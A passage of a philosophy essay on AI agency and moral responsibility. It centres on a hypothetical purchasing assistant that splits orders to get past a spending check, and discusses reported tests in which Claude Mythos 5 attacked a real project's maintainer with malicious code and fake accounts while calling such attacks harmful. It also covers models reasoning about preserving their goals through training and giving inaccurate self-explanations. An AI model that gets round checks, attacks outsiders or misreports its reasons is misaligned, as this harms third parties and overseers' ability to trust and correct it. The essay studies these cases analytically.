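Here $\pi_u(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if the system pursues goal $u$, and $d(y\mid x)$ is their probability if it follows device rule $d$. The weights $w$ represent how plausible each hypothesis was before the outputs were observed. In one version, a device rule that takes $\ell$ bits to write down gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a rule consisting of a long list of special cases gets a low weight.

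Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The middle columns of the table give the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of hypothesis assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explained as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
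| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, though neither does well |

For the straight path, the gap of 6.85 corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because the calculation allows for a switch of goals. If it didn't, the agent figure would rise to 92.1, which is worse than the device figure. A system can therefore change its goal partway and still count as an agent, as long as it rarely does so.

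This test does not depend on what happens between inputs. The subscripts number the exchanges rather than measure time, so a sequence of ten calls gets the same result whether they came a second or a month apart. Orseau and colleagues also state that an "entirely reactive" system can invite the intentional stance. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well, and much the same is true of a language model.

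However, before applying the test, someone must decide which inputs and outputs belong to one system. A reviewer could apply it to Thursday's run, to everything the office's installation has ever done, or to everything the newer model has done in forty offices. The reviewer might find a goal in each of these histories, and the goals could differ. The formula does not determine which history belongs to the agent, so it does not settle the question of unity.

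### Two causal tests

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent roughly as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects on the world. A *policy* is whatever determines how a system chooses its actions, including any randomness. If $\pi_m$ is the policy the system has when its actions take effect through mechanism $m$, the central requirement can be simplified to

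$$\pi_m\neq\pi_{m'}\quad\text{for some change of mechanism from } m \text{ to } m'.$$

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. The thermostat alone doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its design process together adapt.

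A language model can adapt to a change without its designers' help if its input describes the change. Suppose the office's spending check starts adding up each week's orders, and a note in the memory file explains this. If the model stops splitting orders and looks for cheaper paper instead, that is evidence that it split orders because doing so got the paper past the check. If it keeps splitting them to no effect, the splitting is more like the thermostat's behaviour. All this adaptation can happen within one call. Being idle only means that the assistant can't respond to a change until something calls it and its input reports the change.

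MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the verdict of Kenton and colleagues' algorithm depends on how somebody draws the causal diagram. In an example about a mouse, the algorithm finds an agent if the diagram includes extra variables for the mechanisms and finds none if it leaves them out, though the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, which gives a matter of degree and not a yes or no. For one decision among $n$ options, their measure comes to

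$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\ln\tfrac1n\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\,\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid a,s]}.$$

MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. $U$ is the proposed goal, $s$ the situation and $a$ the action. The comparison policy $\pi_\beta$ favours actions that serve $U$, to a degree set by $\beta$, and is otherwise as random as possible, so it assumes nothing beyond the goal. The score measures how much better this policy predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. A system that chooses at random scores 0, and the highest possible score is $\ln n$. The score is averaged over decisions, so idle time does not affect it.

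### Eight workarounds in ten

Suppose a reviewer finds ten occasions on which something blocked the purchasing assistant. A supplier had run out, for example, or a form rejected an entry. On eight of these occasions the assistant found another way to get paper, and on two it stopped. One hypothesis is that it was pursuing the goal of getting paper, which predicts a workaround at each obstacle with probability 0.9. The other is that it was following fixed rules, a few of which happen to get round obstacles, and this predicts a workaround with probability 0.3. The evidence then favours the goal by

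$$\frac{0.9^8\times0.1^2}{0.3^8\times0.7^2}=\frac{6561}{49}\approx134\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

If the reviewer started with even odds, the goal hypothesis is now more than 99 per cent probable. But with two options at each obstacle, the best goal-based policy predicts a workaround with probability 0.8, so the behaviour scores only $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2+\ln2\approx0.19$ out of a possible 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The score measures how closely the behaviour follows the goal rather than how sure we can be that there is one, so another ninety cases in the same proportion would raise the odds enormously without changing the score.

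The odds also depend on which rival explanation the reviewer considers. A rule such as "if a check blocks an order, split it" would predict workarounds at the spending check just as well as the goal does. The reviewer can rule out such a rule only if the obstacles differ enough that no short list of rules covers them all.

The calculation treats each of the ten cases as separate evidence, which is doubtful if they all come from one conversation. The transcript of the first workaround is then part of the input for the second, and a model may simply continue the pattern. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found that agents became more susceptible to this kind of pattern-matching as the text in front of them grew. Suppose the assistant has no goal and works round the first obstacle with probability 0.3, but having done so once, repeats the behaviour with probability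 0.8 each time. If the first obstacle was one of the eight, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.9^8\times0.1^2}{0.3\times0.8^7\times0.2^2}\approx1.7\ \text{to}\ 1,$$

which is hardly evidence at all.

If the ten cases come from ten conversations with no shared memory, the model can't be copying its earlier behaviour, so the figure of 134 is much more reliable. But the cases are then evidence only of a disposition in the model, or in one of the personas it can display, because ten one-minute conversations could produce the same figure even if the model never kept to a goal for longer than a minute. Ten obstacles in one long conversation can show that something kept to a goal from beginning to end. Conversations that share a memory file fall in between, because the model can pick up order-splitting from notes it made in an earlier run.

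### Whose goal the evidence supports

Even overwhelming odds that the behaviour is goal-directed don't show whether the goal is the manager's, the developer's or the assistant's own. The reviewer can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If the manager withdraws the instruction and the assistant stops buying paper, the aim of having paper came from the manager. If the same model also works around obstacles when it books travel or tidies files, the persistence came from training. If the provider installs another model and the workarounds stop, the memory file was not enough to produce them.

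A goal that came from training need not be the developer's goal. A developer who rewards a model for finishing tasks, because customers want their tasks finished, may produce a model that finishes them by getting round spending checks, which neither the developer nor the customers wanted. Ward points out more generally that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. In the purchasing case, the manager may well have supplied the aim and training the readiness to get round checks, without anyone choosing the combination. Calling the combination the assistant's own goal is reasonable if that only means that no other party had it, but it does not follow that the assistant adopted the goal or could give it up.

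### Whether a goal survives a long task

Arike and colleagues measured how well agents keep to an assigned goal in a simulated stock market. The agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm called Apex Capital, and its standing instructions told it either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, which called for buying different shares. News articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders then pressed it towards the other goal, though none of them told it to switch. The researchers defined drift as

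$$GD=\phi_b-\phi_e,$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. Negative results count as 0. An agent that goes from 80 per cent to 60 per cent scores 0.2.

All four models drifted to some extent. When the goal was stated plainly, average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal reduced drift significantly. With that instruction, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

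Those models date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 trading quarters, except in the older GPT-4o-mini. They then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o-mini had traded for 30 quarters and drifted, with the same instructions but with GPT-4o-mini's lapses in the transcript. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, generally moved further from the goal. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

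This resembles the case of the purchasing assistant, in which a newer model took over an older one's records. It also affects which candidate the goal should be attributed to. A newer Qwen model pursued profit when given a clean start but kept buying for low emissions when given GPT-4o-mini's transcript. The weights were identical in both cases, so the best description is that the drifted goal belonged to the thread and Qwen took it up. GPT-5.1, however, kept to the instructions whatever the transcript contained, so how much of a goal passes along a thread depends partly on the model that receives it.

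In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had one model trade for profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in its standing instructions to low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons first adapted well. The models that didn't switch were continuing a record of trades made under instructions that no longer existed, though an observer who saw only the trades might admire their persistence. It is unclear whether these models overlooked the change or gave the record more weight.

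These results come from one artificial task, mostly with ten runs per condition. Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the agent had to put insured patients first, despite pressure from messages and deaths to treat the sickest first. They found that the effect of an inherited transcript depended heavily on the setting.

### Preferences in separate conversations

Research on preference coherence examines what stays the same in a model across prompts that share no transcript. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked each model many separate questions, each a choice between two described outcomes, and then tried to fit all its answers to a single scale of value. Larger models fitted such a scale better and were less likely to choose in circles, such as by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Since one question could not influence the next, the consistency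 must have come from the weights. This is evidence of lasting preferences in a system with no memory, although choosing between two sentences has no consequences for the model and may not predict what it does in the middle of a task.

A goal can also affect later calls through training. In October 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without being asked to, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A call that influences training in this way affects later calls without leaving them a note, because training changes the model's weights. The behaviour was only occasional, so it is weak evidence of a settled aim, but it does show that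 a system that runs only when prompted can produce reasoning about what its successors will do, including how to keep their goals the same.

### The attacks that Mythos 5 called harmful

The best evidence that a model's actions can differ from its judgements comes from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could extract a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and the test had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*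 (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI with simulated tools. They used *compaction*, in which a model on a long task summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The summary does the same job as the purchasing assistant's memory file. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From each edited summary, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns in some runs, and in others asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

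After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions in place. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested this way showed some gap between their answers and their actions.

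Anthropic also ran replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

To measure how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a legitimate target but could attack an outsider instead. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while none of the other six models exceeded 8 per cent. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5, a related model, mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. This difference matters under Kenton and colleagues' definition because it suggests which changes in circumstances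 would alter each model's behaviour. Making an attack easier would probably produce more attacks from Mythos 5 and might make little difference to Opus 5.

The low rates for newer models are harder to interpret because these models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned about this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, so its results are easier to take at face value. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. All the experiments involve cybersecurity challenges, where it is reasonable to expect a simulated target.

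### What the split implies for unity

The models' apparent beliefs, and not just the strength of their desires, changed with what they were doing. In the attacking runs, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred this from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. This makes it difficult for an interpretationist to explain both the answers and the attacks with a single set of beliefs and desires. A single set would be enough if the models had believed the attacks were harmful and carried them out anyway because they wanted something else more.

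Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model's aim of finishing the task influences its conclusions. They suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect. On their reading, the model's goal stays fixed and its beliefs change to fit the goal. That fits a single agent with a familiar human failing better than two agents with different values.

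The run of Mythos 5 that answered the question and the run that attacked started from the same summary, but neither had access to what the other produced. In the terms used for threads, they were two branches, each with an equal claim to continue the original run. The attacking run had not given the answer, so it would also be a mistake to describe the result as one agent openly contradicting itself to the researchers. By contrast, a person who tells a safety inspector that a machine needs its guard, then removes the guard an hour later, remembers the conversation while doing it, so we can hold the statement and the act against that person together.

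The result therefore counts most against treating the *model* as an agent with one set of beliefs, because both branches had the same weights but different apparent beliefs. It counts less, but still somewhat, against treating a single run as a unified agent. In the simulated scenarios, a single transcript often contained both a statement that an internet service was real and a statement that it was simulated, and the model did not always resolve the contradiction before it acted.

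Rovane's criterion is whether a system treats such a conflict as something to resolve once it has both sides in view. Järviniemi and colleagues came nearest to testing this with the "DO NOT ATTACK" section, which reduced attacks from every run to about one run in eight. But that section was an instruction, and obeying an instruction is different from acting on one's own judgement. A more direct experiment would put the model's own answer into the summary and then let the task continue. With the purchasing assistant, a reviewer could ask Thursday's model whether two orders of 450 euros would get round the spending check, save the reply to the memory file, and see whether the next run still places the orders.

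## Whether a prompted system can be morally responsible

On Friday the office manager finds two invoices for 450 euros each, when the month's paper should have cost less than 500. Tests might show that Thursday's model was trying to get paper and found a way around the spending check. They would not show whether it makes sense for the manager to blame the assistant, ask it to explain itself, or just report a fault. Philosophers use "responsible" for several relations between an agent and an act, and these differ in how much of the agent must persist from Thursday to Friday.

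### Three senses of responsibility

The distinction grew out of a dispute between the philosophers Susan Wolf and Gary Watson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes. Wolf imagined JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up to torture his subjects as his father did and is happy to be that sort of person. Nobody has hypnotised him, so his cruelty is his own. But his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with it, so Wolf thought it might be unfair to hold him responsible.

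Watson replied that there are two kinds of responsibility. An act is *attributable* to you if it expresses what you value, as JoJo's cruelty does. You are *accountable* for it if other people can fairly demand better of you and treat you worse for falling short. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) adds *answerability*, which concerns your judgement about reasons. If you are answerable for an act, it makes sense to ask you why you did it rather than something else.

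Smith (2012) replies to Shoemaker in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* by defending a single account of responsibility, on which being responsible for something means being open to demands to justify it. On this account, a system that can't answer for its acts isn't responsible for them at all. Shoemaker's account allows the system to be responsible in one sense but not another, which makes it easier to describe a system that has only some of a person's capacities.

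Attributability needs very little unity over time. A reviewer could test whether the split order expressed a disposition of the model by giving it Thursday's input twenty more times. If the model splits the order in eighteen runs, the disposition is real, but if it does so in only one, the random choice of tokens had a lot to do with the original split. A disposition alone is not enough, because a car that pulls to the left has one too, and Watson had in mind acts that disclose an agent's values. The split order is a better candidate for such an act if the model also puts finishing the task above following the rules in other kinds of work.

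The other two senses need more, because they concern what can happen after the act.

| Sense | What has to last until Friday | The purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Nothing, if the disposition was there on Thursday | Plausible for the model, if reruns also split the order |
| Answerability | The reasons or a good record of them, and something that can defend or disown the act | Partial, and only during a call that receives the record |
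| Accountability | Something that understands the complaint and can lose or change something because of it | Doubtful |

An agent can escape blame by having an excuse or by being exempt. If a typing error in the memory file had put the limit at 5,000 euros, the assistant would have an *excuse*, as a person would. An agent is *exempt* if nobody can reasonably demand better of it, as with a small child. P. F. Strawson said that we take an "objective attitude" to exempt agents, and regard them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This describes fairly literally what a provider does with a model that misbehaves. But people also train children whom they will later hold responsible, so retraining a model does not by itself show that it is exempt.

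### Answering for what an earlier run did

It seems obvious that you can be blamed only for what *you* did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that this leaves open whether what has to stay the same is the living organism, the psychologically continuous person, a shorter-lived self with strong direct connections, or only a momentary experiencer. Facts about identity alone do not determine which matters for blame.

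Sebo (2015), in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that responsibility could survive even if every agent lasted only a few seconds. The later agent would not have performed the earlier act, but people are often responsible in some way for what others do. Members of a team are complicit in a joint project even if they work on it at different times. Someone who hands over a gun is to blame for what they should have foreseen. People can also be fairly criticized for a character they share with a wrongdoer, or be obliged to make up for an act they had no part in. Sebo thinks these relations explain why people answer for their own pasts. Such short-lived agents are hypothetical in the human case, but some people already describe separate calls to an AI system in a similar way.

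Suppose the conversation that placed the orders has ended and nobody reopens it. The manager can still judge what happened in it, as we judge the dead. But blame usually invites a reply. Michael McKenna describes it as part of an exchange in which one person acts, another blames them, and the first gives an account, perhaps an apology. If the software sends the old transcript back to the same model with the manager's complaint at the end, the exchange can continue. On the thread and virtual instance views, the complaint then reaches the party that acted.

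The manager is more likely to open a new chat, in which a model reads the order log and writes that it is sorry. Sebo observes that a president may have to apologise for a war she did not start and would never have started, because taking office commits her to answering for her country. She can also pay compensation and change policy. An ordinary new chat has no such office, but a company could create something like one by letting the assistant cancel orders and record complaints for every later run to read. If Friday's call cancels the second order and records that the limit applies to the month's total, its apology has some practical effect.

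Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, argues that an AI agent can simulate regret but cannot truly apologise, repair the damage or bear a sanction. The claim about repair seems too strong, because an agent that cancels an unwanted order corrects the budget whether or not it feels regret.

If the provider retrains the model until it no longer evades spending checks, there may be little left to criticise. Sebo describes a man who has an affair in Las Vegas, where he discovers a side of himself he had not known about. He then comes to his senses, confesses to his wife and promises never to put himself in that situation again. On the time-slice view, the man who comes home was not complicit in the affair. He is still open to some criticism, because he would have been tempted too, and he has to make it up to his wife. The retrained model is in a similar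 position if traces of its old disposition remain, and the provider can test for them.

If no trace remains, any liability has to rest on something else, possibly on having benefited. Sebo gives the example of an heir who discovers that the family money came from selling drugs, and who ought to give it up. In the purchasing case, the office got 900 euros' worth of paper and the model got nothing, so any liability based on benefit would fall on the company.

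A provider might also suspend purchasing in all forty offices because the assistant in one of them split an order. Sebo imagines identical twins who each decide to drive home drunk. One kills a child, and the other gets home safely. The lucky twin is not to blame for the death, but the family can fairly ask what his twin's act implies about him. Two installations with the same weights are even more alike than twins, so one split order justifies a precaution in every office, but not a penalty for the other thirty-nine installations, which have not split an order.

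### Whether an explanation reports reasons or reconstructs them

If the manager asks on Friday why the assistant placed two orders, the new call may produce the explanation that the spending check blocks single orders above 500 euros. This is probably right, but anyone with the order log and the company's rules could have worked it out. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle call the relationship between a model's after-the-fact explanations and its earlier outputs "dubious", based on research from 2023.

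In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models wrote this reasoning before they answered. An explanation from a new call the next day is based on even less information about how the model reached its answer.

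*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) includes a clear case of a model reconstructing an explanation of its own reasoning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, the model described the usual method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, instead of its own calculation.

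But some of a model's reports draw on its earlier internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a Claude model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, this time also planting a representation of bread in the model's internal states from before the reply. The model now tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The text was the same both times, so the model must have used its earlier states to judge what it had intended. The ability was unreliable, however. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.1 detected a planted concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

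So it matters which call the manager questions. If the same model is given Thursday's complete transcript, it can rebuild much of its earlier state and may be able to report its reasons. A different model given only the order log has to infer those reasons as an outsider would.

Even the same model can give a misleading answer. In the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model's answers to researchers' questions about the attack often did not match its reasoning in the runs where it attacked.

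The reviewer can get better evidence by rerunning Thursday's input without the spending check and seeing whether the model still splits the order. Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests this kind of causal test.

People also misreport their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice. We still hold people answerable for their choices, partly because answering for an act involves defending or disowning it now, as well as recalling what caused it. A later call can likewise disown splitting the order as wrong, even if it can't identify why the earlier run did so. But the manager has little reason to care about this judgement unless it affects the next order.

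### Does responsibility require consciousness?

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides writers on AI and moral agency into two camps. One holds that a sufficiently complex functional organisation could make an AI system a moral agent, while the other holds that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, set out what the philosopher Kenneth Himma calls the standard view. On this view, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and recognise moral requirements, and both abilities depend on consciousness. Consciousness alone is not enough, since a bear that steals food from campers is conscious but does not deserve blame. Formosa and colleagues think current AI systems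 lack even basic agency, but they do not rule out a future system that has a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. We could hold such a system responsible for wronging someone, even though they believe only conscious beings can themselves be wronged.

The case for requiring consciousness is strongest for accountability. Blame is supposed to hurt, and a system that can't feel anything would process a reprimand like any other input. The case is weaker for attributability, because rerunning Thursday's input can reveal a disposition even if we don't know whether the model is conscious. If models were conscious only while they ran, they could feel a reprimand only if it arrived as part of a call.

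Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments and regard its acts as its own. Without using the term "consciousness", Keshet makes a similar kind of argument to those that appeal to it. The agent's thoughts must mean something to the agent itself, whereas a thermometer's reading of "22°C" means something only to the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models also fail this condition. They have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disavow an output, and drawing tokens at random varies their outputs without giving them a choice.

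Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but that point counts equally against humans, whose brains are noisy too. Some of the supporting evidence is also out of date. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training and that models learn without correcting their own output, but developers now train reasoning models by having them sample text and adjusting them according to the results. The objection therefore can't rest on next-word prediction alone, and the claim that models lack a perspective needs its own argument, although this training doesn't show that anything means something *to* a model.

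### Is a normative commitment enough?

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, also bases responsibility on commitment but tries to make commitment testable from the outside. Drawing on Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein says that commitment to a norm doesn't require always following it, but does require being ready to criticise yourself, or accept criticism, when you fall short, and to try to do better. An agent that breaks a norm it is committed to is open to blame, while a system that breaks a norm without that commitment is merely incompetent.

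Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will be able to read beliefs and desires inside AI systems any time soon, and so proposes a behavioural test called *meta-reflection*. A system has this capacity towards a goal if it keeps doing the best it can as its limitations change, switching strategy when necessary. The changes that defeat it show how strong its commitment is. For example, one vegan might eat meat when very hungry or to be polite, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. If $B_1$ is the set of conditions under which one system's performance breaks down, and $B_2$ the set for another, the first has the stronger commitment when

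$$B_1\subsetneq B_2 ,$$

meaning that everything that defeats the first also defeats the second, and something else defeats the second as well. An assistant that breaks the budget only when the paper has run out is therefore more committed to the budget than one that breaks it then and also whenever a supplier offers a discount. It can't be ranked against one that breaks it only for discounts.

By this test, the split order is evidence for a commitment to getting paper, because the model changed its strategy when the spending check made that goal harder to reach. It is also evidence against a commitment to the budget, which the model gave up at the first obstacle. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, the assistant may have been incompetent about the budget rather than blameworthy. To find out, the manager could point out the mistake and see whether the assistant keeps to the limit under new pressures.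 A prompted system can pass such a test only if something carries the criticism from one call to the next, or if the model already has the disposition it needs.

The test may be too easy to pass, however. A chess program also adapts to its limits if it searches further ahead when it has more time and switches to quicker methods when its clock runs low. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system that adapts this way to win at chess is committed to winning. But the program does not criticise itself for a bad move, and it can't take criticism from anyone else. If the program counts as committed, then commitment on this account does not require the readiness for self-criticism that made commitment seem relevant to blame.

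### Is agency something people attribute?

Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, rather than a property a system has in itself, and that it depends on accountability. Treating something as an agent partly means praising or blaming it, recognising that it is entitled to do certain things, and expecting it to meet obligations. All six definitions of agency they examined from 1990s AI research mentioned control over behaviour, but only one included any element of accountability.

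They suggest asking users of AI agents whether they would blame an agent for a failure, given that the model will not learn from it, or give it a present and expect something in return. They think these questions still sound absurd, which suggests that people do not yet treat AI systems as agents in the full sense. The point about learning is weaker for an assistant with a memory file, because a complaint in the file can change what later runs do, though adding the complaint could also be described as correcting a setting.

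This view suits prompted systems because people can agree to treat a whole installation as one party without finding anything inside it that lasts between calls. But if being responsible depends entirely on a community's practices, it is hard to explain how the community could be wrong. For example, most of us think a village that tried a pig for murder would be mistaken in holding the pig responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics raise the same objection to Strawson.

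### Does the corporate model transfer?

Companies might be an example of something that can be responsible without a humanlike mind. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that the comparison with AI fails because companies are made up of people and act through them. Punishing a company can prompt its shareholders to supervise the board better, but punishing an AI system puts no such pressure on its parts. They imagine a racist programmer who writes a mortgage-approval program and later gives up racism. The program would keep discriminating, whereas a company would change if all its members gave up racism.

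Their second argument is about control. They say that even if a company has intentions, it got them from its members and cannot refuse to do what its members decide, so it nearly always has an excuse, like a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has tampered with. They believe an autonomous AI system avoids this difficulty because it acts without going through anyone else.

But this argument seems to apply to AI systems too. The mortgage program got its racism from the programmer and had no way to reject it. A language model gets its dispositions from training and its task from a prompt. If a company is excused because other people supplied its attitudes, it is hard to see why a model would not be. Alternatively, one could say that attitudes from an outside source can still be one's own, which would support the case for holding both companies and models responsible.

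Bhargava and Velasquez also say that punishing an AI system cannot hurt innocent people in the way that punishing a company hurts its cleaners. The system has no innocent people among its parts, but punishing it can still hurt people who depend on it. If a provider suspends the purchasing assistant everywhere, thirty-nine offices that did nothing wrong may run out of paper. Their main point about the difference in structure still holds, and List acknowledges this difference.

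### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could leave nobody responsible for a harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns can change the rules it acts on.
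3. Its maker and operator may then be unable to predict or control what it does.
4. So it would be unfair to hold them responsible, and the machine is not a fit subject of responsibility either.

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. The purchasing model's weights were fixed before it reached the office, so the provider could test it first. But nobody wrote a rule telling it to split orders, and no provider can check every possible input. The responsibility gap therefore comes from unintended results of training and from the instructions and records that accumulate in the scaffold.

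One reply is that there is no responsibility gap to fill. Bhargava and Velasquez, writing about companies, say that a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. This is a good point about blame, since an earthquake can destroy a town without anyone being at fault. But a supplier would still want to know who will pay for the second order, and the argument does little to discourage firms from releasing systems they do not understand.

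Another reply is that the people involved are usually responsible indirectly. Carolina Sartorio's principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, says that if you are responsible for one thing and it causes another, you are also responsible for the second, provided you knew or should have known it might happen. Employees split purchases to get under approval limits long before language models existed. Whoever gave an AI system permission to buy, with a check on each order but not on the running total, should have expected something similar. They did not need to foresee the specific two orders of 450 euros. This reply closes much of the responsibility gap for familiar kinds of failure, but less of it for new kinds.

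For the remaining cases, someone can agree in advance to answer for the system. Sebo's president and the parent who apologises for a child's broken window are liable through a role they took on, even if they did nothing wrong. Truthdig proposes a similar role for AI agents. A publicly named "human-of-record" would authorise what the agent may do, to whom and with what data, and could stop it at any time. This person would answer for the agent even when it went beyond those limits. The arrangement settles who must explain, apologise and put things right, without establishing who was to blame. It works whether or not the assistant is one agent from Monday to Thursday.

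Fleig-Goldstein would close the gap by building systems with commitments strong enough to make them accountable. If this succeeded, it would add a responsible party, but that party might not be able to pay the supplier.

### Blaming the system to protect people

Truthdig warns that giving AI systems the status of persons would encourage "responsibility laundering", in which people excuse themselves by saying that the agent did it. Timaite and Castelle use the term "agency washing" for companies that avoid liability by presenting their products as independent agents. Their suspicion is reasonable, since firms that describe their products as autonomous would gain if the products took the blame. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, who said that nobody had told it to attack Scott Shambaugh, would benefit in a similar way if people believed that account.

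However, blaming a system does not logically reduce anyone else's blame. In Sebo's example, the person who fires the gun is to blame for the shooting, and the person who handed it over is still to blame for doing so. Similarly, the manager could truthfully say that the model chose to split the order, and the company could still be at fault for letting one model place orders with such a weak check. Laundering occurs when someone cites the model's choice as a reason to stop asking about the company's fault.

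People can avoid blame just as easily by denying that the system is an agent. A provider that calls the split order a "glitch" suggests a random fault, although the model might do the same thing in eighteen of twenty runs. Calling it a glitch makes it harder to ask why the provider released a model with this disposition.

A named human can also be given blame that belongs elsewhere. Elish (2019) coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. If the company makes the office manager the human-of-record but shows the manager only one order at a time, the manager could not have seen that anything was wrong on Thursday. Holding the manager accountable for the assistant would be fair only if the manager could see the month's total and stop the second order before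 it went out.

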